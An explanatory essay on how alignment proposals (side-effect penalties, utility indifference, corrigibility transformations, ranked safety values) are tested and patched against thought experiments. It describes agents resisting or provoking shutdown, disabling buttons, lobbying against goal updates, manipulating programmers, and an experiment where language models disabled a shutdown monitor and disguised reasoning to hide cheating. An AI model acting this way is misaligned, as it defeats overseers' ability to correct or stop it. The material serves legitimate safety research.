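# Testing alignment proposals against intuitive cases without overfitting to them

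## How a thought experiment tests an alignment proposal

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Some researchers write formal proposals, which are mathematical rules, such as a penalty or a training objective, meant to make a system behave safely. They often test a rule on imagined situations before anyone builds the system. For instance, they work out what an agent following the rule would do in a room with a vase and ask whether that would be acceptable. If not, they change the rule and try again.

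Philosophers were testing definitions of knowledge and theories of right action against invented stories long before alignment researchers used the method, and they have argued at length about how much such tests prove. People in both fields worry that a rule revised often enough will pass every existing story but fail the next one.

### One round of test, failure and patch

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of an office cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward only for its task, it will probably knock over a vase in its path when that saves time. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the surroundings that the task does not call for. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible harm. So the designer tries a general penalty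 for changing the surroundings.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a clean floor, loses 1 for every minute it takes, and loses 5 for every object in the room, other than dirt, that ends up different from how it started. This scoring rule is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Since the robot can't be certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the robot picks the action with the highest expected utility.

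*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form as r − β·d, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and β is the penalty per unit of d. For the cleaning robot, d is the number of changed objects, β is 5, and the baseline is the room as the robot found it.

In the test, a vase stands on the robot's direct route, which takes two minutes, and the way round takes three. Without the penalty, the robot goes straight through because that scores 8 points and going round scores 7. With the penalty, going straight through scores only 3, so the robot goes round and the proposal passes.

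In another room, a worker has left a sandwich on her desk, and there is a 90% chance she will come back to eat it. The robot needs three minutes to clean. It can then leave her alone, or stand in the doorway for two more minutes until she gives up. An eaten sandwich counts as a changed object, so leaving her alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5. Blocking the door has an expected utility of 5, so the robot blocks it.

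Amodei and colleagues predicted that an agent that loses points for any difference from the starting state would resist change from every source, including other people. The sandwich case is a counterexample, a test case in which the proposal produces a result that we judge to be wrong. The designer responds with a patch, a change that gets the proposal past a known counterexample. Under this patch, an object counts as changed only if it differs from how it would have been if the robot had stood still the whole time.

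| Test case | Robot's option | No penalty | Penalty for change since the start | Penalty after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | Straight through it | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Vase | Around it | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sandwich | Leave the worker alone | 7 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Sandwich | Block the door | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The patched rule passes both cases, but Amodei and colleagues point out that standing still is not always harmless. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it, and the rule's baseline of "no change" would then include an accident.

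### Deriving the behaviour and judging it

Each of these tests took two steps. The first was to calculate which action scores highest, given the utility function and the room. The second was to judge whether a cleaning robot may keep someone from her lunch. Cohnitz and Häggqvist, in *Thought Experiments in Current Metaphilosophical Debates*, compare the description of a case to the set-up of a laboratory experiment, since a person can know the set-up without being committed to any particular result. Keeping the steps separate helps because they go wrong in different ways.

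The calculation can depend on a detail the story omits. With the first penalty, the robot blocks the door only if it puts the chance of the worker's return above 40%, so a story that never mentions this probability doesn't settle what the robot does. A robot that cannot predict people would leave her alone, and the story would no longer be a counterexample. The verdict can also depend on omitted details. If the sandwich has spoiled, for example, blocking the door seems kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* describes the same difficulty in philosophy, where readers can fill out a short story in several ways, some of which don't refute the theory it was written to refute.

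Sometimes a thought experiment misleads because whoever devised it overlooked a possibility, even though they reasoned correctly about the others. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite because a spear thrown at its supposed edge would either fly on or be stopped by something beyond the edge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) points out that we can now conceive of a space that is finite but has no edge, like a circle in one dimension.

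Shutdown is the example from alignment where people dispute both steps. Suppose the robot has an off switch and someone is walking over to press it. If she presses it before the floor is clean, the robot never collects its 10 points, so it does better by keeping her away. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that almost any utility function gives an agent such an incentive. They would like agents to have a different disposition, which they call corrigibility. A corrigible agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it keeps itself and any agents it builds open to correction.

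In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) first objects to the calculation. An agent won't necessarily resist shutdown just because staying on would serve one of its goals. It may have other goals, such as respect for what people want, and what it does depends on how it weighs them. For example, if the cleaning robot gets 20 points for obeying a shutdown order, it will obey.

The agent may now try to provoke the shutdown order, because 20 is more than 10. Soares and colleagues count this as a failure, because an agent that wants its programmers to switch it off might do harm to make them do it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, arguing that encouraging shutdown may not be a fault in an agent whose actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Both sides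 seem right about the situation they have in mind. This suggests that the verdict depends on the circumstances, and that "the agent caused its own shutdown" doesn't give enough detail to judge.

### Bad behaviour and badly fitting words

Some test cases check whether a formula matches the ordinary meaning of a word, rather than whether an agent behaves well. Amodei and colleagues considered limiting an agent's impact by penalising "empowerment", an existing measure of how much information an agent's possible actions carry about the future state of the world. An agent with a button that cuts the power to a million houses can either press it or not, which is one bit of information, so its empowerment is tiny although its possible impact is enormous. Conversely, if somebody nearby writes down everything an agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum while its impact may be slight. Neither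 agent has misbehaved, so the cases show only that the formula doesn't match the ordinary meaning of "impact".

The same paper also describes a case about behaviour, in which an agent penalised for empowerment might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. We can call the power button a concept case and the smashed vase a behaviour case. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, the philosopher Edouard Machery draws a related distinction between cases that bear on knowledge or responsibility themselves and cases that bear on our concepts of them or on what the words mean.

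The difference matters for a safety proposal because a definition that fits a word badly does no harm by itself. A measure of change might count a spinning fan as constant, major change to the room, and the robot might still clean the floor without incident. A definition that fits well doesn't guarantee safety either. If the designer sets the penalty at half a point per object, the definition of "changed" is as good as before, but the robot goes through the vase again because that route scores 7.5 and the alternative scores 7.

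A mismatch between a formula and the word it is meant to capture becomes dangerous when an agent has a reason to look for it. Soares and colleagues make this argument about deception. Suppose programmers add a penalty for deceiving them to an agent that still gains from their having false beliefs. The penalty then gives the agent a reason to search for odd ways of influencing those beliefs that the formula doesn't count as "deception". A concept case therefore points to a possible problem, but someone still has to calculate whether an agent would exploit the mismatch and what harm that would do.

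### Why researchers imagine the cases

Engineers can test an ordinary cleaning robot by building it and watching what it does. Soares and colleagues could not do this in 2015 for systems with at least human-level general intelligence, because such systems did not exist and might not for some time. They also wanted to work out methods of correction before anyone built systems able to resist correction.

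That reason has weakened since. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI said some of their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks they had been given. That September, Dario Amodei, who was first author on the cleaning-robot paper and now heads Anthropic, warned that swarms of AI agents could be able to seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months, if companies did not put more time into safeguards. Researchers can therefore test some of the old stories on real models. But the proposals are meant for agents more capable than these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found early signs of the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control, though not at the level required, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated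 that judgement in August.

Current models are also a limited guide to future ones. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that extending current trends misses the new abilities that keep appearing as models grow. Another way to look ahead is to ask what a perfect optimiser would do. Steinhardt acknowledges that this approach ignores most of what is known about neural networks, including how they generalise, and that it is good at pointing to problems but tends to get the details wrong.

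The other reason to use a thought experiment rather than a real trial is that some failures leave no chance to try again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and notes that experts disagree about how likely this is. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who is at the pessimistic end, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Someone with a lower estimate could still prefer to find a proposal's flaw in a thought experiment rather than in a deployed system.

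The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarises Garfinkel's doubt that toy thought experiments are strong evidence about AI risk. This doubt seems fair when applied to forecasting, but rejecting a proposal requires less. To show that a rule is unsafe in general, one needs a situation that could plausibly arise and a correct derivation of what the agent would do in it, but not an estimate of how probable disaster is.

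### What a pass is worth

One sound counterexample refutes a rule that is supposed to hold everywhere, but passing a test case is weaker evidence in the rule's favor. Cohnitz and Häggqvist remark that being able to invent a possible case that fits a theory does little to show that the theory is true. The patched cleaning rule, moreover, passes the sandwich case because the designer changed it until it did. Changing a rule this way risks overfitting, which means matching the known cases, including any errors in them, so closely that the rule does worse on new ones.

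An agent that searches for high scores makes this worse, according to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. In its example, an AI system with the goal of human happiness starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to a drug not yet invented, then to paying humans to administer the heroin, then to an advertising campaign, and the programmers penalise each in turn. After the last penalty it goes back to taking out the rubbish. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit and notices that it could rewire brains directly. The behaviour looked fine after every patch, but the system's options kept changing, and the best remaining option tended to lie just outside the latest prohibition.

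The argument applies only to an agent that searches for whatever scores best, in a world with too many possibilities to check, with a goal that its designers cannot state completely. In noughts and crosses, designers can check every square, so they can finish patching. A commenter on the article, addressed as Paul in the replies, largely agrees but concludes instead that a design of the form "maximise this, except by those methods" looks so obviously doomed that sensible researchers would be working on something else.

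Patching sometimes ends for a better reason, which is that someone finds the structure behind the special cases. *Patch resistant*, an article on the same theme, describes how early AI researchers tried to use formal logic to reason about everyday causes. For example, an alarm suggests a burglar, unless there was an earthquake. Their systems needed more and more special cases until causal models captured the underlying structure, from which those cases followed.

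It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a patch has found such a structure or just moved the fault elsewhere. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives an example in which a patch that stops agents from undoing their own good work also removes their reason to shut a door they have left open to the wind. Krakovna and colleagues found that their penalty avoided every bad incentive they tested for, but wrote that there may be others they had not considered. A proposal can pass every case on a long list, which raises the question of when such a result is evidence about the next case.

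## Utility indifference: compensating an agent for being shut down

Utility indifference is a method for removing an agent's reason to resist shutdown. If the agent would lose utility by shutting down, its designers add the same amount to the outcomes in which it shuts down, so it gains nothing by interfering. Researchers have tested and patched this idea since 2010. Early on, they also wrote down the behaviour they wanted, which makes it easier to see what each patch achieved.

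The idea comes from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who in *Utility indifference* (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard who will blow it up at the first hint that it is turning against people. The guard offers little protection, because a clever AI would start by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful rebellion, it would probably rebel without trying to control the explosives, since the simpler plan is more likely to work. The guard could then stop it.

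Designers could set the two values equal by hand only if they knew how much the AI valued rebellion, and anyone who knew that would just lower it. Armstrong's solution doesn't require them to understand the AI's utility function u. They choose a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that will set off the explosives. For each possible history up to that moment, let U₁ be the utility the AI expects if the event happens and U₀ the utility it expects if it doesn't. In worlds where the event happens, the AI gets a corrected utility:

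v = u − U₁ + U₀

It now expects U₀ in both cases. Armstrong proved that its decisions before the event are the same however likely the event is.

### Five requirements and a button

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, studied the idea in a small model. The agent takes one action, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action. It has a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them so that the agent meets five requirements:

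- It shuts down if the programmers press the button.
- It does not prevent them from pressing it.
- It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
- It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) rejects part of the list, arguing that an AI that wants to shut down could be useful because it would switch itself off instead of doing harm if it learned how to escape human control.

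The obvious combination is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation has a utility of 10, shutdown has a utility of 2, and the programmers press the button half the time. With the button in place, the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Without it, the expected utility is 10, so the agent will disable the button if doing so reduces its utility by less than 4. If shutdown had a utility of 15, the agent would try to make the programmers press the button.

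Setting shutdown to 10 would balance the two, but only for a while. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that won the lottery would have more to gain from normal operation and would want to protect itself again. They therefore recalculate the compensation for each first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Here E is the expected value given whatever follows the bar. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8. The agent now expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 10 with the button and 10 without it, so it won't give up any utility to disable the button.

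Soares and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the chance of the button being pressed, the agent values an action a at exactly E[U_N | not pressed; a]. It therefore won't give up any normal utility just to change that chance, whether by lying to the programmers or by locking the door. This deals with a whole class of counterexamples without listing every way to stop a person from reaching a button.

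### What the compensation fails to protect

Now suppose that keeping the button in working order lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent expects a utility of 9.9 if it maintains the button, whether or not anyone presses it, and 10 if it doesn't, so it chooses not to maintain the button.

Soares and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey a shutdown command lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, and that U_S assigns −1,000 to a shutdown in which the machines keep running. If the agent skips the work, its compensation rises to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so it still expects 10 after a press. If it does the work, it expects 9.9. They prove that the agent will skip the work however small the loss of utility from doing it and however bad the result of skipping it. The compensation makes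 up for any harm that follows a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent that harm. This violates the requirement to build only agents that obey shutdown commands. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the problem to include a wish to preserve the switch, so the formula does not solve the problem by that definition either.

The other failure occurs when the agent can make the button press depend on a coin toss. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth nothing, so an agent that only watches the toss expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the compensation makes a press worth as much as the agent expects when there is no press, so tails is now worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the ban on causing a press. If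 an existing arm presses the button after heads, the agent removes it, which violates the ban on preventing a press.

A coin and an arm seem harmless, but an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might do harm to make the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues add that it might tamper with programmers who were likely to shut it down after news it considered good.

Armstrong's original formula compares worlds with the same history, so it would compare tails with tails, and the agent would get no credit for heads. But the formula works only if both outcomes of the chance event remain possible after every history. With the arm in place, tails makes a press certain, so there is no unpressed world to compare it with, and the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong had warned about this and recommended a quantum measurement partly for that reason. In his later note *indifference utility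 functions*, the change from one utility function to the other has a small chance of failing after a press. The compensation is then based on the utility the agent would expect if someone pressed the button and its utility function stayed the same. After tails, that expected utility is zero, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

Soares and colleagues also thought the coin problem might be fixable. They were less hopeful about fixing the machinery problem, because compensating the agent for utility it has destroyed seems central to the method. They report that the version in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) avoids that failure but still makes an agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

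Part of the difficulty comes from the requirements themselves. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button can't spend any resources on stoppable machines, because a U_N maximiser wouldn't. Somebody has to decide how much normal performance to give up. That amount needs a limit, because otherwise the agent might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

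### Holtman's proofs and the cases they exposed

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, claims to meet all five requirements. He simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent gains 2 units of utility for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button at the end of step six, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. It can also give up a tenth of its output to lobby for a later press. Without compensation, the agent lobbies, and if its lobbying is powerful enough, people never press the button. Holtman compensates the agent when the button is pressed for the difference between carrying on as before and switching to the new goal. With this change, the agent didn't lobby at any of the lobbying strengths shown.

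Holtman blames part of the machinery failure on the 2015 model, which put the utility function outside the world, where nothing could alter it, so the agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman's agent stores its reward function inside the simulated world and judges every plan by its current function. It therefore has a reason to keep the whole function intact, including the part that applies after the shutdown button is pressed.

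This still didn't make the agent look after its equipment. It would not give up one petrol car to save the machinery it would need for electric cars, and it was indifferent between a second assembly line that obeyed a stop signal and one that ignored it. Holtman fixed both cases by adding a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent can no longer achieve a minimum value under its post-press goal. The penalty would not stop the agent from building an unstoppable line that made only petrol engines, because the post-press goal counts only finished cars. For cases like this, Holtman relies on the expectation that an advanced agent would usually prefer subordinates it can redirect. The penalty is therefore a patch that works only for harms the post-press goal measures.

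The proof was more productive. Holtman could not complete it without assuming that the world reacts the same way whichever reward function the agent contains. He asked what an agent could do if that assumption were false, and found a counterexample that nobody had thought of. The agent could build a device that detects when its computing core contains the reward function that applies after the button press, and then sabotages electric-car production. The compensation formula subtracts the value of working under that function. The threat of sabotage lowers this value and so raises the compensation, and the agent lobbies for an earlier press to get it. Holtman then redesigned the compensation so that the proof no longer needed the assumption.

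Holtman's design still depends on the agent preserving its reward function. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its compensation term. It refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the function, it accepts only if offered just over 5,000 cars. Holtman also reran a version of the coin case in which the agent can take a gamble that either doubles one step's production or reduces it to nothing, and can build an arm that presses the button after a loss. An agent with the 2015 formula gambles even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent gambles only when the chance is at least 50%, but it then builds the arm too, which still violates the ban on causing a press. He suggests ensuring that any way of pressing the button leaves the agent worse off.

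Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaces the button with a terminal through which people can upload new reward functions as often as they like. He proves that the agent always acts as if its current function will never change. He then describes a factory where the lobbying comes back even though the proof holds. If the agent ignored an update and went on building petrol cars for three steps, people would break in and disable the petrol machinery. The compensation equals what the agent would have earned by ignoring the update, so the break-in lowers it. Real petrol production is then worth more than the compensation, and an agent with moderate lobbying power tries to delay the update. Holtman notes that an agent can provably satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements, and a sixth that he added about maintaining equipment, and still lobby.

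The proof also has a drawback, because an agent that ignores coming changes will stop production at step six to build petrol machinery that it never uses. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to officials who keep awarding a subsidy until the day it ends, even though they know why it is ending. He regards the blindness as useful because it leaves decisions about the goal to humans.

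### Letting the agent refuse

In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), Rubi Hudson objects that Holtman's 2020 design has problems when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself or the shutdown signal. Hudson's alternative, first posted in 2025, first gives the agent a way to refuse any update, including a shutdown command, without penalty. The agent then has no reason to give up anything to disable the shutdown button. Hudson scores each action by how well the original goal would be met if the agent took that action and refused all updates. The agent gets this score whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It picks the action that scores highest now and receives its reward before the action takes effect, so it can't raise the reward by tampering with its goal later.

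Take the earlier example, and let disabling the button cost 1 and the bonus be 0.1.

| Agent's choice | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button, then work and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button, then work and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent works and accepts shutdown. The same reasoning applies to any method of preventing an update if using it would lower the agent's utility at all, even if the designers never thought of that method, so this removes a class of counterexamples. It also seems to handle the coin example, because an agent that can refuse the press gets nothing after tails with or without an arm, and so has no reason to build one.

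The transformation does not solve the maintenance problem. If maintaining the button lowers the score by 0.1, keeping it scores 9.9 before the bonus and neglecting it scores 10, as before. Hudson acknowledges that the method does not strictly discourage sabotage that doesn't lower the agent's score, and that an agent may block shutdown as a side effect of something else. To meet the requirement about successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that lack the same property, and makes it larger than anything the agent could gain from its goal. This passes the machinery case if someone can specify which actions create such agents. Hudson assumes these actions are known and leaves a full definition to others.

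The proofs also assume that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival and that an action's results don't depend on the agent's internal goal. Real systems may not optimise the goal they are given, so Hudson also ran experiments. In a grid world where an agent had to cross a tile that might trigger a shutdown, agents trained with the transformation usually behaved as intended, while those trained by the other methods almost never did.

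Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, which is consistent with the design, since the transformation isn't meant to improve the original goal. But the models had only read a description of the new goal, so the result shows that they can follow it as an instruction and is weaker evidence about how a model trained to pursue it would behave.

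### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, first considers environments where an agent can switch itself off for zero reward, where some catastrophes earn it a positive reward, and where it can overwrite all its future rewards with a number more than twice as high as any it could otherwise get. He proves that no single reward function makes an agent that maximises its total reward meet all five requirements in every such environment.

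His proposal uses five terms, in order of priority:

1. Deference: the agent gains 1 for waiting for human approval and loses 1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch: it loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it gains 1 if all its messages are true and loses 1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it pays a penalty adapted from attainable utility preservation, an existing impact measure.
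5. Usefulness: it gains whatever the task is worth.

The agent maximises a weighted sum whose weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety terms. For example, if the task is worth at most 10 and the smallest impact that counts is 0.1, weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that let a working button fail in order to save 0.1 would then lose 203. The off-switch game is a simple model in which an agent can let a person decide whether to switch it off. For a single round of this game, Nayebi proves that the best policy meets every requirement except the one about successors, which doesn't arise there. The ranking therefore rules out a class of failures within that model.

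Nayebi says that the ranking avoids his impossibility result, which is hard to accept as stated because a weighted sum of five terms is still a single number for the agent to maximise. The ranking seems to avoid the result because the agent in the off-switch game has no action that overwrites its rewards, and Nayebi suggests building the five terms in permanently. The result also seems not to apply to an agent like Holtman's, which judges the future by its present reward function and so would gain nothing by overwriting it.

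Nayebi's guarantee for agents that act over many rounds, restated in a workshop version published in February 2026, depends on a very restrictive condition. Let γ be the weight the agent gives to each round relative to the one before, and w₁ to w₄ the weights of the four safety terms. The theorem requires, among other things, that w₄ exceed 2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) × γ/(1 − γ). The ranking rules already make the sum in brackets more than 4.5 times w₄, so γ must be below 0.1. Such an agent cares less than a tenth as much about the next round as about the present one, whereas the incentive to resist shutdown comes mainly from caring about the future. The theorem covers successors only because Nayebi defines the action of creating a successor so that the successor inherits the five terms.

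The workshop version also corrects the baseline for the agent's penalties. The 2025 preprint used the same kind of baseline that made the cleaning robot keep a worker from her sandwich, so the agent would have been penalized if a technician fixed a broken off switch. The workshop version compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Nayebi's weights ensure that the penalties outweigh the agent's gains whenever they apply, but the agent can still gain from harmful actions that the penalties miss. Soares and colleagues saw the same problem in a penalty for deception. For example, a misleading statement can be true and so pass the truthfulness test. Nayebi replies that the low-impact term will block such a statement if it leads towards something irreversible. The guarantee therefore depends on how well that term measures impact.

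## Impact measures: fourteen test cases for avoiding side effects

Designers add an impact measure to an agent's goal so the agent will be careful about things they forgot to mention. Most proposals have the same form as the cleaning robot's rule, r − β·d, where d is the distance from a baseline. The designer has to choose the baseline and how to measure the distance, and each choice has its own counterexamples. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, collected fourteen test cases from papers, blog posts and conversations.

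The list of test cases was partly an alternative to a list of desirable properties written by Alex Turner, who designed one of the best-known impact measures. For example, Turner thought a measure should not depend on human values, because designers need it most when they have failed to teach an agent those values. It should also penalise large effects more than small ones, work however the agent represents the world, and give the agent no reason to stop other people from acting. Filan found Turner's list useful but thought that test cases help people focus on the behaviour they want when they are tempted to ask which principles are most beautiful. Turner later stopped endorsing his list as a way to grade impact measures.

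### Choosing a baseline and measuring the change

The cleaning robot's first rule used the starting state as its baseline. The patched rule used the inaction baseline, which is how the world would be if the agent had never acted. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third, the stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, the agent compares the result of its next action with that of doing nothing for that step.

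Comparing only the next moment would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls, the fall is part of the new baseline. Researchers therefore compare the future that would follow the action with the one that would follow doing nothing, assuming that the agent stays idle afterwards in both.

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

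d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over every state x in the set S. In the basic version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 otherwise. The result is the fraction of all states that the agent has put out of its own reach. In a discounted version, R is smaller for states that take longer to reach.

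Suppose a robot moves around a grid with two rows and three columns. It starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands between them. There are 11 possible states, because the robot can be in any of five squares while the vase is intact, or in any of six once it is broken. Before the robot moves, it can reach all 11. If it walks through the vase, it can reach only six, so d is 5/11, or about 0.45. If it goes round the vase, it can still reach all 11, so d is 0.

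If reaching the goal earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1, the direct route scores 8 in two steps and the way round scores 6 in four. With β = 10, the penalty lowers the direct route's score to about 3.5, so the robot goes round.

Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which are goals the agent doesn't pursue but could. Its penalty for taking action a in state s is

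Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designers then divide this by the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing, and multiply by a weight, λ. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives 1 for reaching the bottom left square with the vase intact, and another gives 1 for reaching the bottom right square. Ignoring discounting, walking through the vase reduces the first value from 1 to 0 and leaves the second alone, so the scaled penalty is 1/2.

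The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough in their small environments, because damage that interferes with one goal tends to interfere with many others.

The two formulas also treat gains differently. If an agent is about to be shut down and disables its off switch, it can reach more states than it could by doing nothing. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it adds no penalty, while attainable utility preservation counts any change and so penalises the agent for staying on. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage improvements people would welcome.

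### The fourteen cases

The table sets out Filan's cases with designs that fail them, according to Filan or to the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues.

| What it tests | Case | Wanted behaviour | Designs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage | Vase in the way | Walk round it | Task reward alone |
| Ordinary damage | Two vases, one already broken | Walk round the other | A single fixed penalty for irreversible change |
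| Ordinary damage | Box in the way | Push it aside, not into a corner | Ability to return to the baseline, with any baseline |
| Usefulness | Baking bread | Grind the wheat | Any penalty with too large a weight |
| Other people's choices | Person eating sushi | Leave them alone | Starting-state baseline; lists of permitted changes |
| Undoing effects | Vase on a conveyor belt | Save it, then stop | Some measures with the inaction baseline |
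| Undoing effects | Pink car | Paint it, then stop | Starting-state and inaction baselines |
| Undoing effects | Nuclear plant | Add the safety features | Stepwise inaction baseline |
| Describing the world | Chaotic weather | Cool a data centre normally | Tracking individual air molecules |
| Describing the world | Chaotic hurricanes | Cool a data centre normally | Counting only the total number of hurricanes |
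| Influence on people | Supervisor manipulation | Don't manipulate | Every published method, in Filan's first judgement |
| Influence on people | Coercing impact | Make a sandwich | Exempting whatever people do |
| Disputed | Apricots or biscuits | Unclear | Depends on the verdict |
| Disputed | Normal or mega-breakfast | Probably normal | Depends on the verdict |

Almost any proposal passes the vase case, so passing it is weak evidence that one proposal is better than another. The case is more informative when paired with the bread case. In the grid above, β has to exceed 4.4 or the robot walks through the vase. Suppose that a loaf is worth 10 and that grinding the wheat puts half of all states out of reach. Then β has to be below 20 or the robot never bakes. Any weight between 4.4 and 20 satisfies both cases, but it may not suit the next task.

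The weather case is about how the designer describes the world. On Earth, almost any action eventually moves almost every air molecule, so a measure that tracks molecules gives about the same penalty for running an air conditioner as for starting an ice age. Filan suggests tracking average movement within regions instead. But in the hurricane case, any action changes where hurricanes occur, and regional averages would presumably change with every shift. If the measure ignores where hurricanes go and counts only how many there are, the agent can cool the data centre by steering them into industrial countries, which then emit less greenhouse gas.

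### When to undo an effect

In the conveyor-belt case, the agent's task is to take a vase off a moving belt before it falls off the end and breaks. With the inaction baseline, the agent compares the world with one in which it never acted, where the vase is broken. Once the agent has collected its reward for saving the vase, it can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

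The pink-car case has the same structure but involves a person. An agent paints a car pink, as asked. The owner will notice and post about it online, which changes many computers and minds in ways that are hard to reverse. An agent that tries to make the world look as if it had never acted can trick the owner into not noticing the new colour.

Stepwise inaction removes this incentive. After saving the vase or painting the car, the agent compares its next action with doing nothing from that point, so interfering again adds to the penalty. The same feature causes a problem in Filan's nuclear-plant case, which came from Adam Gleave. The agent has built most of a power plant, which will soon start running, but has not added the safety features. If it stops now, the plant will release radiation. The baseline therefore includes the radiation, and preventing it counts as an impact.

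| Case | If the agent had never acted | If the agent stops now | Inaction baseline favours | Stepwise baseline favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor belt | The vase breaks | The vase survives | Putting it back | Stopping (right) |
| Pink car | The owner sees the old colour | The owner sees pink | Tricking the owner | Stopping (right) |
| Nuclear plant | No radiation | Radiation | Adding safety features (right) | Stopping |

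The agent should restore the original course of events at the plant but not on the belt, because people did not want the radiation but did want the vase to survive. Neither baseline contains that information. One suggestion is to exempt the causal consequences of achieving the goal. This would exempt the owner's surprise at the pink car, but it might also exempt the radiation if the goal is a working power plant.

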